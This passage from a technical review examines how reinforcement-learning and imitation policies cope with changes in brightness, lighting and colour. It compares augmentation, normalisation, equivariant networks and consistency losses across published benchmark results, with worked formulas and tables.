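The most direct test would train a policy on images where luminance and another cue agree, then test it on images where they conflict. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a test of this kind for robot policies that follow language instructions. Training pairs task A with cue A and task B with cue B, and testing swaps the cues. The study counts how often the policy attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction.

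A simulated user could be trained with a bright sphere as the target and a dark cube as the distractor, then tested with a dark sphere and a bright cube. An agent that reaches for the cube is following luminance, while one that reaches for neither has failed in some other way. Both would have a success rate of zero, so the test has to record where the agent reaches.

A second experiment could vary how reliable luminance is. Each group of agents would see the standard grey levels in a different percentage of training episodes (100%, 90%, 80%, 70% or 50%) and random grey levels in the rest. If the fixed renderer causes the overfitting, robustness should improve as the percentage falls. The experiment would also show whether there is a threshold like the one for language-model agents.

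The non-zero-pixel proposal needs to be tested with both depth input and surface highlights switched off. If agents still find a black target on a black background, they must be using something other than the image. For agents trained on a white target against black, the background's brightness could then be raised in steps of 0.01. If the agents follow a strict non-zero rule, they should fail completely at the first step. If they average brightness, their error towards the middle of the image should grow with each step. If they use a filter that subtracts the surroundings, their performance should barely change.

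Researchers could measure how much of the drop in performance comes from accumulated errors by recording an episode under the training luminance, re-rendering the same states with the new luminance, and comparing the policy's actions frame by frame. If the actions differ in only a few frames but the agent nearly always fails when it plays under the new luminance, most of the drop comes from what happens after the first mistakes.

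## Does training on altered images reduce the sensitivity?

Training on altered images can make a policy less sensitive to brightness and colour, but mostly for changes that resemble the ones in training. When Cherepanov and colleagues covered parts of the training images from their platform game with randomly coloured patches, the loss of success at maximum brightness fell from 95.6% to 84.0%, but the loss from changing the platforms' colour rose from 62.8% to 96.0%.

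There are two ways to vary the training images. Data augmentation alters an image after the simulator or camera has produced it. Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings, such as lights and textures, before it renders the image.

### How altered images enter training

In the replay buffer that many Q-learning agents use, each entry holds an image *o*, the action *a*, the reward *r* and the next image *o′*. Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, keep the original images in the buffer and alter them only when the program draws them for an update:

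1. The program draws a random batch of entries.
2. It picks random settings for each entry, such as a brightness factor.
3. It applies the same settings to *o* and *o′*, and to all three video frames that make up each of them.
4. It updates the networks on a mixture weighted 90% towards the altered images.

The action and reward stay the same when an image is altered, so the agent learns that an action has the same value in the altered image as in the original. In imitation learning, the policy learns to output the recorded action for both images.

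Colour jitter varies the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the whole image. In the widely used software library PyTorch, a strength of 0.2 means that the first three factors lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and that the hue rotates by up to 72° either way. PyTorch's brightness setting multiplies pixel values instead of adding a constant, and its contrast setting stretches them around the image's average grey *m*. A contrast factor of 0.8 followed by a brightness factor of 1.125 therefore gives

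o′ = 1.125 (0.8 o + 0.2 m) = 0.9 o + 0.225 m

If *m* is 89 on the scale from 0 to 255, this is 0.9 *o* + 20, the change that lowered the score of Korkmaz's JamesBond agent by 91%. Mild jitter can therefore produce that change, but Korkmaz's results don't show whether training with jitter would have protected the agent.

Random convolution passes the image through a small filter with random weights. Edges stay roughly in place, but colours and even the luminance ordering can change. In a greyscale image, filtering multiplies the grey level of any flat area by the sum of the filter's weights. If the weights add up to −0.5, a target at 0.8 on a background of 0.2 becomes −0.4 on −0.1 before any rescaling, so the target is now darker than the background.

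Overlay blends the training image with an unrelated picture *x₀*:

o′ = M o + (1 − M) x₀

With M = 0.5, overlay is the brightness and contrast formula with α = 0.5 and a β that varies by pixel. Suppose a target has a value of 0.2 and its background 0.6. If the unrelated picture has a value of 0.9 over the target and 0.1 beside it, the target becomes 0.55 and the background 0.35. Overlay can therefore reverse the luminance ordering in one part of the image and not in another, as a shadow can.

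Domain randomisation changes the scene's lights, colours or textures before the simulator draws it, often at the start of an episode. Because the simulator draws the whole scene with these changes, it can produce shadows and highlights that a filter over a finished image can't. In the platform game's background tests, a small example of domain randomisation, policies trained on several background colours performed much better on new colours than policies trained only on black.

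### Why strong augmentation can destabilise value learning

Q-learning trains a network towards a target that depends on its own estimates. The usual loss for one step of experience is

L = ½ [r + γ max Q_target(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

Here *s* and *s′* are the current and next observations, γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and the maximum runs over the next actions *a′*. Q_target is a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps the target from changing too quickly.

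Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, trace much of the instability to altering the next observation. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the best next action has a value of 10 on the original image but 6 or 14 on altered ones. The target is then 5.94 or 13.86 when it should be 9.9. The network learns from these noisy targets and uses its new estimates to compute later ones, so errors can spread until training diverges.

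Altered images can also dominate the updates. If the network can't fit their values well, they produce most of the error, and the estimates for the original images get worse. Hansen and colleagues measured how much alterations changed the Q-values of fully trained agents whose training images had been altered only by small shifts. Random convolution and overlay changed the values considerably, and even a shift changed them a little.

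DrQ (data-regularised Q-learning), a 2020 method by Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, reduces the noise by averaging. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, describe its central step as replacing one Q-value with the mean over several altered copies of the same observation. Applied to the target, this gives

y = r + γ (1/K) Σ Q_target(f(s′, ν′_k), a′_k), summed over K alterations

L_DrQ = (1/M) Σ [Q(f(s, ν_m), a) − y]², summed over M alterations

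The function *f* alters an image with random settings ν, and a′_k is the action the policy picks on the *k*-th altered copy. In the example above, averaging over two independent alterations halves the variance of the target, but it can't correct a systematic error. If the network assigns a value of about 5 instead of 10 to every strongly altered image, the average is also about 5. DrQ works well with small shifts, which hardly affect the Q-values.

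SVEA (stabilised Q-value estimation under augmentation), the method Hansen and colleagues propose, leaves the next observation unaltered. It calculates one target, q = r + γ max Q_target(s′, a′), and trains the network to match it on both the original and the altered version of the current observation:

L_SVEA = w₁ [Q(s, a) − q]² + w₂ [Q(s_aug, a) − q]²

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the two. If *q* is 9.9 and the network gives 9.5 for the original image and 6 for the altered one, the loss pulls both estimates towards 9.9, and the alteration adds no noise to the target. Some methods also have an actor, the part of the network that chooses the actions. SVEA trains the actor only on original images, but the actor still benefits from the altered images because it shares its image-processing layers with the Q-network.

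Later results are consistent with this account. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on tasks with a simulated robot hand, using a base method that guards against diverging Q-values. With this safeguard, agents trained with strong augmentation learned about as well as those trained only with shifts.

### Early evidence for changing colours

In October 2020, Grigsby and Qi published an early comparison that separated lighting from other visual changes. They modified the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. Their version can redraw each task with new floors, backgrounds, body colours, camera positions and lights without changing the physics. The lights vary in position and properties such as diffuseness, within limits chosen to keep the important objects visible.

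All agents trained on the default appearance with random crops, and some also trained with colour jitter. They were then tested in 100 altered versions of each task. The table shows the share of the return that agents lost compared with the default appearance, calculated from averages over five training runs.

| Task | New lighting, crops only | New lighting, with jitter | New body colour, crops only | New body colour, with jitter |
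|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 2% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Walker | 10% | 2% | 40% | 8% |
| Finger | 5% | 0% | 43% | 5% |
| Cheetah | 55% | 39% | 34% | 7% |
| Cartpole | 2% | 6% | 34% | 12% |
| Hopper | 13% | 8% | 54% | 18% |

Jitter reduced the average loss of return under a new body colour from 46% to 9%. Under new lighting, the average loss fell only from 14% to 9%, partly because most agents lost little even without jitter. On Cheetah, however, even the agents trained with jitter lost more than a third of their return under new lighting, so Grigsby and Qi's conclusion that all methods adapted well to lighting does not hold there.

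When the camera moved, jitter did not consistently help. The return was slightly higher than with crops alone in two tasks and lower in the other four. Jitter changes only colours, so there is little reason to expect it to prepare an agent for a camera shift, which changes where things appear in the image.

Random convolution gave similar results to jitter in the three tasks where Grigsby and Qi tested it. In Ball in Cup, a new floor cut the return of agents trained with cropping alone by 84%, but cut the return of agents trained with random convolution by 2%. Grigsby and Qi also rendered one state of the game with hundreds of different floors and recorded the output of each agent's image-processing layers. The output varied much less across floors in the agents trained with random convolution.

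None of these methods worked well when all the changes were applied at once. In the walking task, jitter raised the return under the combined changes from 28 to 72, compared with about 925 under the default appearance.

### Benchmarks and scores since 2021

Two other benchmarks based on the same movement tasks appeared in 2021. The Distracting Control Suite varies backgrounds, colours and camera positions. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark uses random colours and moving video backgrounds and became a common test for methods such as SVEA. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2023 that such a narrow set of tasks encouraged researchers to tune their methods to the benchmark.

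Their own benchmark, RL-ViGen, added driving, indoor navigation, and manipulation with robot arms and hands. They compared eight methods in one code base and found that none was best everywhere. PIE-G, which starts from a network trained on ordinary photographs, was generally strongest when appearance and lighting changed. In the driving tests, which varied rain, wet roads and light, SRM did best, and PIE-G did poorly in dark night scenes.

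Spectrum random masking (SRM) replaces some of an image's spatial frequencies with those of a random noise image. If the mask covers the zero frequency, the image takes on the average brightness of the noise, so SRM can act as a kind of brightness augmentation.

DrQ also coped with the new driving conditions to some extent, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that the agent had settled on much the same actions whatever the image showed. If so, it was robust because it ignored the image, like the blind rule in the platform game.

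By 2025, scores on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark had risen well above SVEA's. *Efficient Training of Generalizable Visuomotor Policies via Control-Aware Augmentation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports average returns over seven tasks with new backgrounds, where the maximum return is 1,000.

| Method | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 654 | 435 |
| SGQN | 745 | 647 |
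| EAGLE | 833 | 761 |

EAGLE, the paper's own method, uses a learned mask to protect the parts of the image that matter for control. It also copies an expert policy that receives the simulation's true state, which most real-world agents would not have. The reported scores measure robustness to backgrounds and don't show how the methods would respond to a uniform change in brightness.

Zhao and colleagues also tested overlay without the mask or the expert. It raised the return on hard backgrounds from 105 to 257 but lowered the return in the training environment from 628 to 468. With the same overlay, a policy that copied the expert instead of learning Q-values reached 827 in the training environment. This fits the idea that overlay mainly disrupts value learning, but the expert also made the task easier in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

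### Brightness and colour in the platform game

The 2026 platform-game experiments test brightness changes more directly. Cherepanov and colleagues chose eight of their hardest pairs of training and test appearances and trained PPO with cutout colour, an augmentation that covers a rectangle of the image with a random colour. The table gives the share of training success lost in six of the pairs.

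| Change at test | Loss with ordinary PPO | Loss with coloured patches |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| Radial light | 98.3% | 89.0% |
| Four point lights | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Hue rotated by 180° | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Seven distractors that look like the character | 92.0% | 66.0% |
| Cyan platforms turned red | 62.8% | 96.0% |

The improvement at maximum brightness is small in practical terms, since the policy still fails in 84% of episodes. It is also hard to interpret, because the filter may have hidden much of the scene.

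The distractor result is unsurprising, because the patches and the distractors both add irrelevant coloured shapes to the screen. The results with two new backgrounds are also unsurprising, because during training the patches had regularly put other colours where the policy would otherwise have seen only black. When random noise replaced the black background, ordinary PPO's return fell to −1,979, while PPO with patches reached −304. With a purple background, the returns were −1,489 and −261, respectively.

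The patches never change the colour of everything at once, which may be why they barely helped with the hue rotation. Cherepanov and colleagues don't explain why the patches worsened results on the red-platform test. The policies may have learned to ignore coloured blocks that aren't cyan, because such blocks were usually patches, and so treated red platforms as patches too. The hue rotation also turns the game's default cyan platforms red, and the policies trained with patches had almost the same success rate in both tests, 3% and 4%.

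The two sets of runs also used different code. The augmented policies were trained with the method's official PyTorch implementation, and the ordinary policies with a JAX program. All the augmented policies reached 100% success in training, while the ordinary ones sometimes failed to learn. Some of the differences in the table may therefore not be caused by the patches. Training ordinary PPO in the PyTorch code would settle this, but the paper doesn't report such runs.

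PPO with random crops, DrQ, SVEA and CURL did not learn the game, with success rates of about 1% even with the visual appearance used in training. (CURL trains a network to give similar internal representations to different crops of the same image.) Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that crops and shifts disrupt the on-screen positions that the policy needs to judge distances and time its jumps. Crops also sometimes removed the character from view.

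The comparison between the two PPO variants supports this explanation, since the one with coloured patches learned perfectly. The explanation is less convincing for DrQ, because a small shift moves the character and the next obstacle together, leaving the distance between them unchanged. DrQ, SVEA and CURL also learn differently from PPO and might have failed in this game for other reasons. Their failure does not show how well they would handle changes in brightness, because a policy first has to learn the task.

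### Evidence from imitation learning

Imitation learning avoids unstable targets because the recorded action stays the same however much the image changes. This makes each alteration's effect on robustness easier to isolate, although the results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of imitation policy on four simulated robot-arm tasks. Their baseline was the success rate of a policy trained with random crops and tested under the original appearance. They subtracted the success rate under each changed appearance from this baseline, so a gap of 0.39 means a drop of 39 percentage points. The table gives averages over all tasks and policies.

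| Training images | New lighting | New lighting with shadows | New background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Crops and colour jitter | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Crops and overlay | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Crops and saliency-guided overlay | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Jitter removed about three quarters of the gap when the intensity and colour of the light changed, but only about two fifths with shadows, which were absent from the training images. This would be expected if jitter prepares a policy mainly for changes that affect the whole image in the same way. Overlay changes each region differently, and policies trained with it performed much better with shadows.

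The comparison is not entirely fair to jitter, because Zhuang and colleagues added it only in 50 extra rounds at the end of training, at a strength of 0.2, while they used overlay in the main training for up to 600 rounds. Stronger jitter from the start might have done better. The study also compares only methods published by 2023, so it doesn't show how newer robot policies would respond.

Saliency-guided overlay replaces the constant blending factor with a saliency map, calculated for the network's internal representation instead of its final output:

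o′ = S o + (1 − S) x₀, where S = min(saliency, 0.8)

A pixel with a saliency of 0.1 keeps 10% of its original value, and one with a saliency of 0.9 keeps 80%. The proportion kept is capped at 80%, so even the most important pixels change a little.

Altering the important regions of the image, as well as their surroundings, seems to matter for robustness. In a smaller test on three tasks, Zhuang and colleagues compared the full method with a version that replaced only the surroundings, so the target always looked the same. Both had a gap of 0.06 with distractors, but with a new background the gap was 0.55 for this version and 0.13 for the full method.

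### Re-rendering recorded demonstrations

Domain randomisation can't redraw a recording of a real robot with a different bowl or table, because the scene didn't come from a simulator. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative video model instead. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, describes the recorded scene and changes one detail in the description, such as the colour of an object. The video model then redraws the demonstration to match the new description, guided by the outlines in each original frame. The recorded actions stay the same, and the language model rewrites the robot's instruction if necessary, for example from "black bowl" to "red metal bowl".

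In simulation, Kim and colleagues compared a policy trained only on original demonstrations with one for which half of the training examples came from redrawn demonstrations. Under the original appearance, their success rates were 96.9% and 96.5%, respectively. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes cameras, textures, lighting and other conditions, training with redrawn demonstrations raised the success rate from 82.3% to 85.5%.

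None of this gain came from lighting, although the edited descriptions often mentioned it. Kim and colleagues suggest that words about lighting change the generated picture less directly than words about texture. Methods that relight robot recordings address lighting more directly.

The largest gain, 22.5 percentage points, was for new camera positions, which the edits didn't target. The video model tends to change the whole scene even when the description changes only one detail, and Kim and colleagues think this made the policy rely more on the scene's structure. Augmentation can therefore help with changes it wasn't designed for, and its effect is hard to predict from the intended edit alone.

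Tests on two real robots gave clearer results for colour. The first robot learned from 43 recordings with a red cube. Asked to pick up a blue cube with a red one beside it, the robot failed in all 21 trials, but succeeded in 9 after training with redrawn recordings. The second learned four tasks from 100 recordings with black objects. Training with redrawn recordings raised its success with recoloured objects from 0 of 40 trials to 19 of 40.

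The redrawn recordings included blue cubes for the first robot and several object colours for the second. The tests therefore show that generated images can replace missing real ones, but they don't show that the policies would handle colours absent from both the real and the generated images. Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with colour jitter, arguing that jitter can't change one object or material separately. That is true, but jitter takes almost no computation, and it would be useful to know how policies trained with it perform on the recoloured objects.

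### How closely do the training changes have to match?

Hansen and colleagues give a theoretical reason why augmentation should help with similar changes. A new appearance is an alteration of the original image, with settings that are unknown during training. If the training alterations cover a wide enough range of settings, they will probably include the new ones, so the policy will have trained on images like those in the test.

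The altered training images need not match the test conditions exactly. In the robot-arm simulations, diffuse light was four times as strong in the brightest test scenes as in the darkest. Jitter at a strength of 0.2 varies brightness only 1.5-fold, yet it closed most of the gap. The type of change seems to matter more than the exact range, since the same jitter helped much less with shadows and very little with new backgrounds.

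The choice of augmentation should therefore depend on where the policy will be used. Jitter may be enough for a camera whose exposure varies. A robot near a window needs training images with uneven light, made by overlay or by a simulator that moves its lamps. Coloured patches and crops are not good substitutes for changes in brightness.

### The costs of altered images

Stronger augmentation often makes the original task harder to learn. In Grigsby and Qi's experiments, jitter lowered the return on the Finger task under the default appearance from 917 to 799, although it hardly affected training in most of the other tasks. An agent trained for a limited number of steps may therefore become more robust but perform worse on the original task.

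Some methods also need much more computing. With the small images in the robot-arm study, calculating saliency took about 1.5 times as long as training. Zhuang and colleagues cut the augmentation time per batch from 0.70 to 0.22 seconds, without a noticeable loss of performance, by storing old saliency maps and updating only a tenth of each batch. Redrawing demonstrations requires running a large video model on every camera view of every episode. SVEA, in contrast, adds no parameters to the network and no extra passes through it.

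Augmentation can also remove information that the task requires. All these methods assume that an action has the same value before and after the alteration:

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a)

This fails if a robot is told to pick up the red cube and a hue change turns the cube blue. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting the instruction, but ordinary colour jitter leaves the instruction unchanged.

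Luminance can carry the same kind of information. Suppose an agent has to touch the brighter of two otherwise identical balls, with grey levels of 0.8 and 0.3. Inverting the image changes these to 0.2 and 0.7, so the correct ball is now the darker one. If training includes both versions, the agent can no longer tell from the image which ball to touch. Random convolution can cause this problem because its weights can be negative.

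Brightness and contrast jitter doesn't reverse which of two objects is brighter, but clipping can make them equally bright. When a task depends on which object is brighter, the jitter therefore has to be mild enough to keep the objects distinct.

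## Can the input or the network be made insensitive to brightness?

Simple arithmetic on the input can exactly cancel a uniform change in brightness or contrast, as long as no pixel values clip. Shadows and changes to a single object are harder to cancel, so researchers have built networks and training objectives designed to give the same output under different appearances. In simulated robot tasks with changed lighting, one such network raised the success rate of an imitation policy from 41% to 70%. The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker, partly because many tests replace the background with a video, which is a different problem from a change in lighting.

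### Normalising each image

The simplest method subtracts the image's mean *m* from every pixel and divides by the standard deviation *s*:

z = (o − m) / s

If every pixel changes to αo + β with a positive α, the mean becomes αm + β and the standard deviation becomes αs. The normalised value is then

z′ = (αo + β − αm − β) / (αs) = (o − m) / s = z

The network therefore receives exactly the same numbers as before. The table applies this to the four pixels used earlier.

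| Change | Pixel values | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Brightness +0.2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Brightness +0.3, clipped | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | −1.43, −0.39, 0.65, 1.17 |
| Third pixel redrawn at 0.3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 | −0.99, −0.11, −0.55, 1.65 |
| Shadow over the last two | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.51, 0.90, −0.30, 0.90 |

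Mild clipping does only moderate damage here. Redrawing one pixel is worse in one respect, because it also changes the normalised values of the three unchanged pixels. A large bright distractor could therefore alter the target's input values even if the target had not changed.

The second and fourth pixels now have the same value, so no rule based only on a pixel's own value can undo the shadow. Undoing it requires information from the surrounding pixels.

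Normalisation has a stronger effect on images with only two grey levels. If the target covers a share *p* of the image and is brighter than the background, its normalised value is √((1 − p)/p) and the background's is −√(p/(1 − p)). For a target of 100 pixels in a 120 by 80 image, these are 9.75 and −0.10, whatever the original grey levels. If the target is darker, only the signs flip. A simulated user with flat shading and no distractor would therefore receive only two kinds of image, one with a brighter target and one with a darker target, so training on one pair of grey levels for each would cover all other pairs.

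In many programs, "normalisation" also means subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation, both taken from a large photo collection. This doesn't cancel a brightness change, because the constants stay the same when the image gets brighter.

### Edges and ratios

Another option is to give the network the differences between neighbouring pixels, which cancel β but not α, like the subtracting filter discussed earlier. Ratios cancel α but not β. They are useful when the lighting changes, because dimming a lamp scales the light from a surface rather than subtracting a constant from it.

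In the four-pixel example, the ratios between neighbouring pixels are 2, 1.5 and 1.33. With the shadow over the last two pixels, they become 2, 0.75 and 1.33. Only the ratio across the shadow's border changes, whereas normalising the whole image changed every value. However, the border still looks like a real edge, and ratios are undefined for a pure black background and very noisy for a nearly black one.

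*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark for CNSN, a method based on normalisation. On the four tasks with a CNSN score, CNSN averaged 833 under random new colours, compared with 875 for SVEA and 421 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method without protection against visual changes. On hard video backgrounds, CNSN did better than SVEA, with 615 against 508.

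These results don't show how well normalisation handles brightness. The colour test changes more than overall brightness, so the cancellation above doesn't apply.

### A network with the symmetry built in

*Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARROT, a network whose output stays exactly the same under certain brightness shifts. CARROT is an imitation-learning method based on a diffusion policy, which gradually refines random numbers into a short sequence of actions like those in the demonstrations. It changes only the part of the policy that processes images.

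The design relies on equivariance, which means that a known change to the input causes a known change in the output. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change at all. CARROT works in four steps:

1. It makes eight copies of the image, with the lightness raised by 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 1.75. Values above 1 fold back, so 1.1 becomes 0.9, and values above 2 start again from 0.
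2. Its filters combine information across the copies as well as across positions in the image. They use the same weights wherever in the cycle of copies they start.
3. At each position, it keeps only the largest output among the eight copies.
4. It turns each resulting map into a keypoint, an average position weighted towards the strongest outputs. The policy receives 32 keypoints per camera.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 0.2 and 0.6. The eight copies are (0.2, 0.6), (0.45, 0.85), (0.7, 0.9), (0.95, 0.65), (0.8, 0.4), (0.55, 0.15), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.35). If the image gets brighter by 0.25, its copies form the same cycle but start at (0.45, 0.85). The filters' outputs also shift along the cycle, so the largest output doesn't change. The layers in between normalise their values over all eight copies, so they don't depend on the starting point either.

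"Lightness" here is the midpoint between the largest and smallest of a pixel's three colour values. It differs from relative luminance. Pure blue and pure yellow both have a lightness of 0.5, but relative luminances of 0.07 and 0.93.

The invariance is exact only for shifts in multiples of 0.25 that keep every pixel in range. Under such shifts in tests, CARROT's keypoints moved by at most 0.00005 in image coordinates from −1 to 1, while an ordinary diffusion policy's keypoints typically moved by 0.23. Yang and colleagues prove that, for other changes, the keypoints move by at most a constant times the distance between the new set of copies and the nearest point in the original cycle.

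The guarantee doesn't cover changes in contrast, or even a lamp that is half as bright. Halving the light turns linear pixel values of 0.2 and 0.6 into 0.1 and 0.3, which subtracting the same amount from both can't do. Normalising each image would cancel this change exactly. The comparison leaves out per-image normalisation, which is much simpler, so it is unclear how much of CARROT's advantage requires the more complex network.

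The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three groups of simulated robot-arm tasks and three training runs. To darken the images, Yang and colleagues lowered the lightness by 0.25 and set negative values to 0. The last column uses the lighting tests from LIBERO-Plus, which change the lamps before the simulator draws the scene.

| Method | Unchanged | Darkened | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
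| Ordinary diffusion policy | 87.3 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Training with lightness jitter | not given | 55.1 | 51.3 |
| RetinexNet | 57.5 | 73.7 | 44.5 |
| Zero-DCE | 58.4 | 74.2 | 56.9 |
| Stem-OB | 86.6 | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| CARROT | 88.1 | 78.8 | 70.2 |

RetinexNet and Zero-DCE brighten dark images before they reach the policy. They improved performance on darkened images but lowered it by about 29 points on unchanged ones, partly because Yang and colleagues tested them with a policy that had never trained on their output. Retraining the policy on brightened images might remove much of this drop. Stem-OB, which uses an image generator to add noise to the training images, caused almost no drop on unchanged images but helped much less on darkened ones.

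The jitter was also weak because each demonstration received only one fixed shift. A stronger version trained the policy on all eight copies of every image. On one group of tasks with new lighting, this policy succeeded in 57.1% of trials, compared with 50.8% for ordinary jitter and 71.7% for CARROT. It also took 3.2 times as long to train as CARROT.

Exact invariance alone doesn't explain CARROT's success. A variant that processed each copy separately before taking the largest output was also exactly invariant, but it succeeded in only 62.3% of trials on these tasks. One possible reason is that the negative of an image, in which dark and light are swapped, produces the same eight copies in reverse order. CARROT's filters can use this order to distinguish an image from its negative, but a network that ignores the order can't, so it loses the information about which regions are brighter.

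Yang and colleagues also break down the results by type of lighting change. CARROT scored 70.1% when the intensity changed, 69.8% for direction, 69.6% for highlights and 69.1% for shadows. These similar scores are weak evidence that it handles shadows as well as dimming, because one test scene can include several of these changes and count towards several scores. CARROT is also the only method whose intensity scores are identical to its overall scores in all three groups of tasks, which may be a copying error.

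On one group of tasks, CARROT trained on 10 demonstrations per task did better under new lighting than an ordinary diffusion policy trained on 50. CARROT takes about 9% longer to compute each set of actions.

### Making values and actions agree

A training objective can also push a network to respond alike to different versions of the same scene. Sun and colleagues' method, SCPL, adds several such terms to SAC. Given an original image *s* and an altered version s_α, it trains the Q-network with

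L_Q = [Q(s, a) − y]² + [Q(s_α, a) − y]² + λ{[Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a)]² + [Q(s_α, a) − Q(ŝ_α, a)]²}

The first two terms train both versions towards the same target *y*, as SVEA does. For the other two, SCPL finds the pixels that most affect the Q-value and sets all others to 0, which gives ŝ and ŝ_α. Removing those other pixels should not change the Q-value. A separate loss trains the network to predict the reward and the next image's features from both versions.

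SCPL also penalises differences between the action probabilities for the two versions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL = Σ π(a | s) log[π(a | s) / π(a | s_α)], summed over all actions *a*

If a policy jumps with probability 0.95 on the original image and 0.40 on the altered one, the divergence is 0.70. Raising the second probability to 0.90 lowers the divergence to 0.02.

The benefit depends strongly on what the test changes. The table gives average returns over five tasks.

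| Method | New colours | Hard video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 411 | 145 |
| SVEA | 895 | 467 |
| SGQN | 870 | 747 |
| CG2A | 926 | 736 |
| SCPL | 930 | 853 |

SCPL's 4-point lead over CG2A on new colours is too small to be meaningful with three training runs. Sun and colleagues write that SCPL won 13 of their 15 comparisons, but their table puts it first in only 10, including a tie. They also trained separate agents for the two kinds of test, with random convolution for colours and overlay for videos, so the results don't show that one agent can handle both.

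Most of the improvement on colour changes probably comes from the altered training images. SAC with the value and action terms reached about 870, slightly less than SVEA, which has neither the pixel-masking terms nor the action penalty. On hard videos, SAC with those terms scored 819 and SVEA scored 467, so the extra terms seem to matter much more there.

Driving tests in the CARLA simulator provide better evidence about lighting. The agents trained at noon in clear weather, then drove in several other conditions. Most of the sunset tests included rain, but one noon condition and one sunset condition had wet roads without rain. Between these two, the distance driven without a collision fell by 52% for SCPL, 65% for SVEA, 92% for SGQN and 95% for SAC. A low sun also changes shadows, colours and glare, so the comparison doesn't isolate brightness.

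Sun and colleagues give a theoretical reason for making actions agree. They state that the lost return is at most C × D_KL, where D_KL is the largest divergence in any state, C = 2εγ/(1 − γ)², and ε is the largest difference between any action's value and the policy's average value in the same state. However, this limit is too low for small changes. Suppose a single choice decides whether an agent earns 1 or 0 at every later step, with γ = 0.5. Lowering the probability of the right choice from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the return by 0.1, but the formula gives a maximum loss of only 0.04.

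A standard argument gives a safe limit:

lost return ≤ (2ε / (1 − γ)) √(D_KL / 2)

This allows a loss of 0.20 in the example. Similar actions still guarantee a similar return, but halving the possible loss requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

### Making predictions agree

Some agents plan by predicting the results of their actions. TD-MPC2, for example, turns each image into a list of features and predicts how they will change over the next few steps. If a change in the image's appearance distorts the initial features, the errors carry over into every later prediction.

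Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, try to prevent this in TD-MPC2. They shift all training images by a few pixels and blend half of them with unrelated photographs. Let *z* be the features of a training image, which may be blended, z_w the features of an image that is only shifted, and z_s the features of the same image after blending. The two added losses are

L_dynamics = ‖d(z, a) − z_w(next)‖²

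L_encoder = ‖z_s/‖z_s‖ − z_w/‖z_w‖‖²

The function *d* predicts the next features. The first loss trains the features predicted from a blended image to match those of the next unblended image, and does the same over several prediction steps. The second loss pulls together the features of the blended and unblended versions of the same image.

Park and colleagues tested six movement tasks with seven kinds of visual change, using ten training runs per method. Three of the changes affect the lighting: a new lamp colour, a new lamp position, and a lamp that circles the agent once every 200 or 400 steps. The random lamp colours also vary in brightness, but no test changes brightness alone.

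VIGOR's average return over all seven changes was 778, compared with 752 for SRM, the next best method, and 599 for plain TD-MPC2. VIGOR ranked first or close to first on each of the three lighting changes. With the harder lamp colours, plain TD-MPC2's normalised score was only about 0.32. VIGOR did not lead on video backgrounds, where SimGRL scored highest on the harder version, so VIGOR's overall advantage does not come only from videos. However, the overall average combines lighting changes with videos and camera shifts.

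Park and colleagues conclude that VIGOR is robust because of its consistent features, not the choice of augmentation. The method did work well with three kinds of strong augmentation, but the augmentation still matters. On two of the tasks, VIGOR reached 83% of its full score when trained only with small shifts, and 62% when trained with every image blended instead of half of them. The drop from blending every image fits the earlier finding that strong augmentation can destabilise value learning.

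With both losses removed, the method kept 76% of its full score, but its average of 626.5 exactly matches that of plain TD-MPC2 on the same tasks, so this version apparently trained without blended images too. A better control would be TD-MPC2 trained with its ordinary losses and half its images blended.

### Learned masks

An earlier approach, *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024), tried to remove irrelevant parts of the image before the policy received it. A small network multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1. This network learns from the same loss as the Q-network, without labels for the important objects, and adds only 0.2% more parameters.

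Masking is best suited to distracting backgrounds, and Grooten and colleagues tested their masking method, MaDi, mainly on those. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, MaDi averaged 632 on hard videos, against 467 for SVEA, but the comparison doesn't include a MaDi score for new colours.

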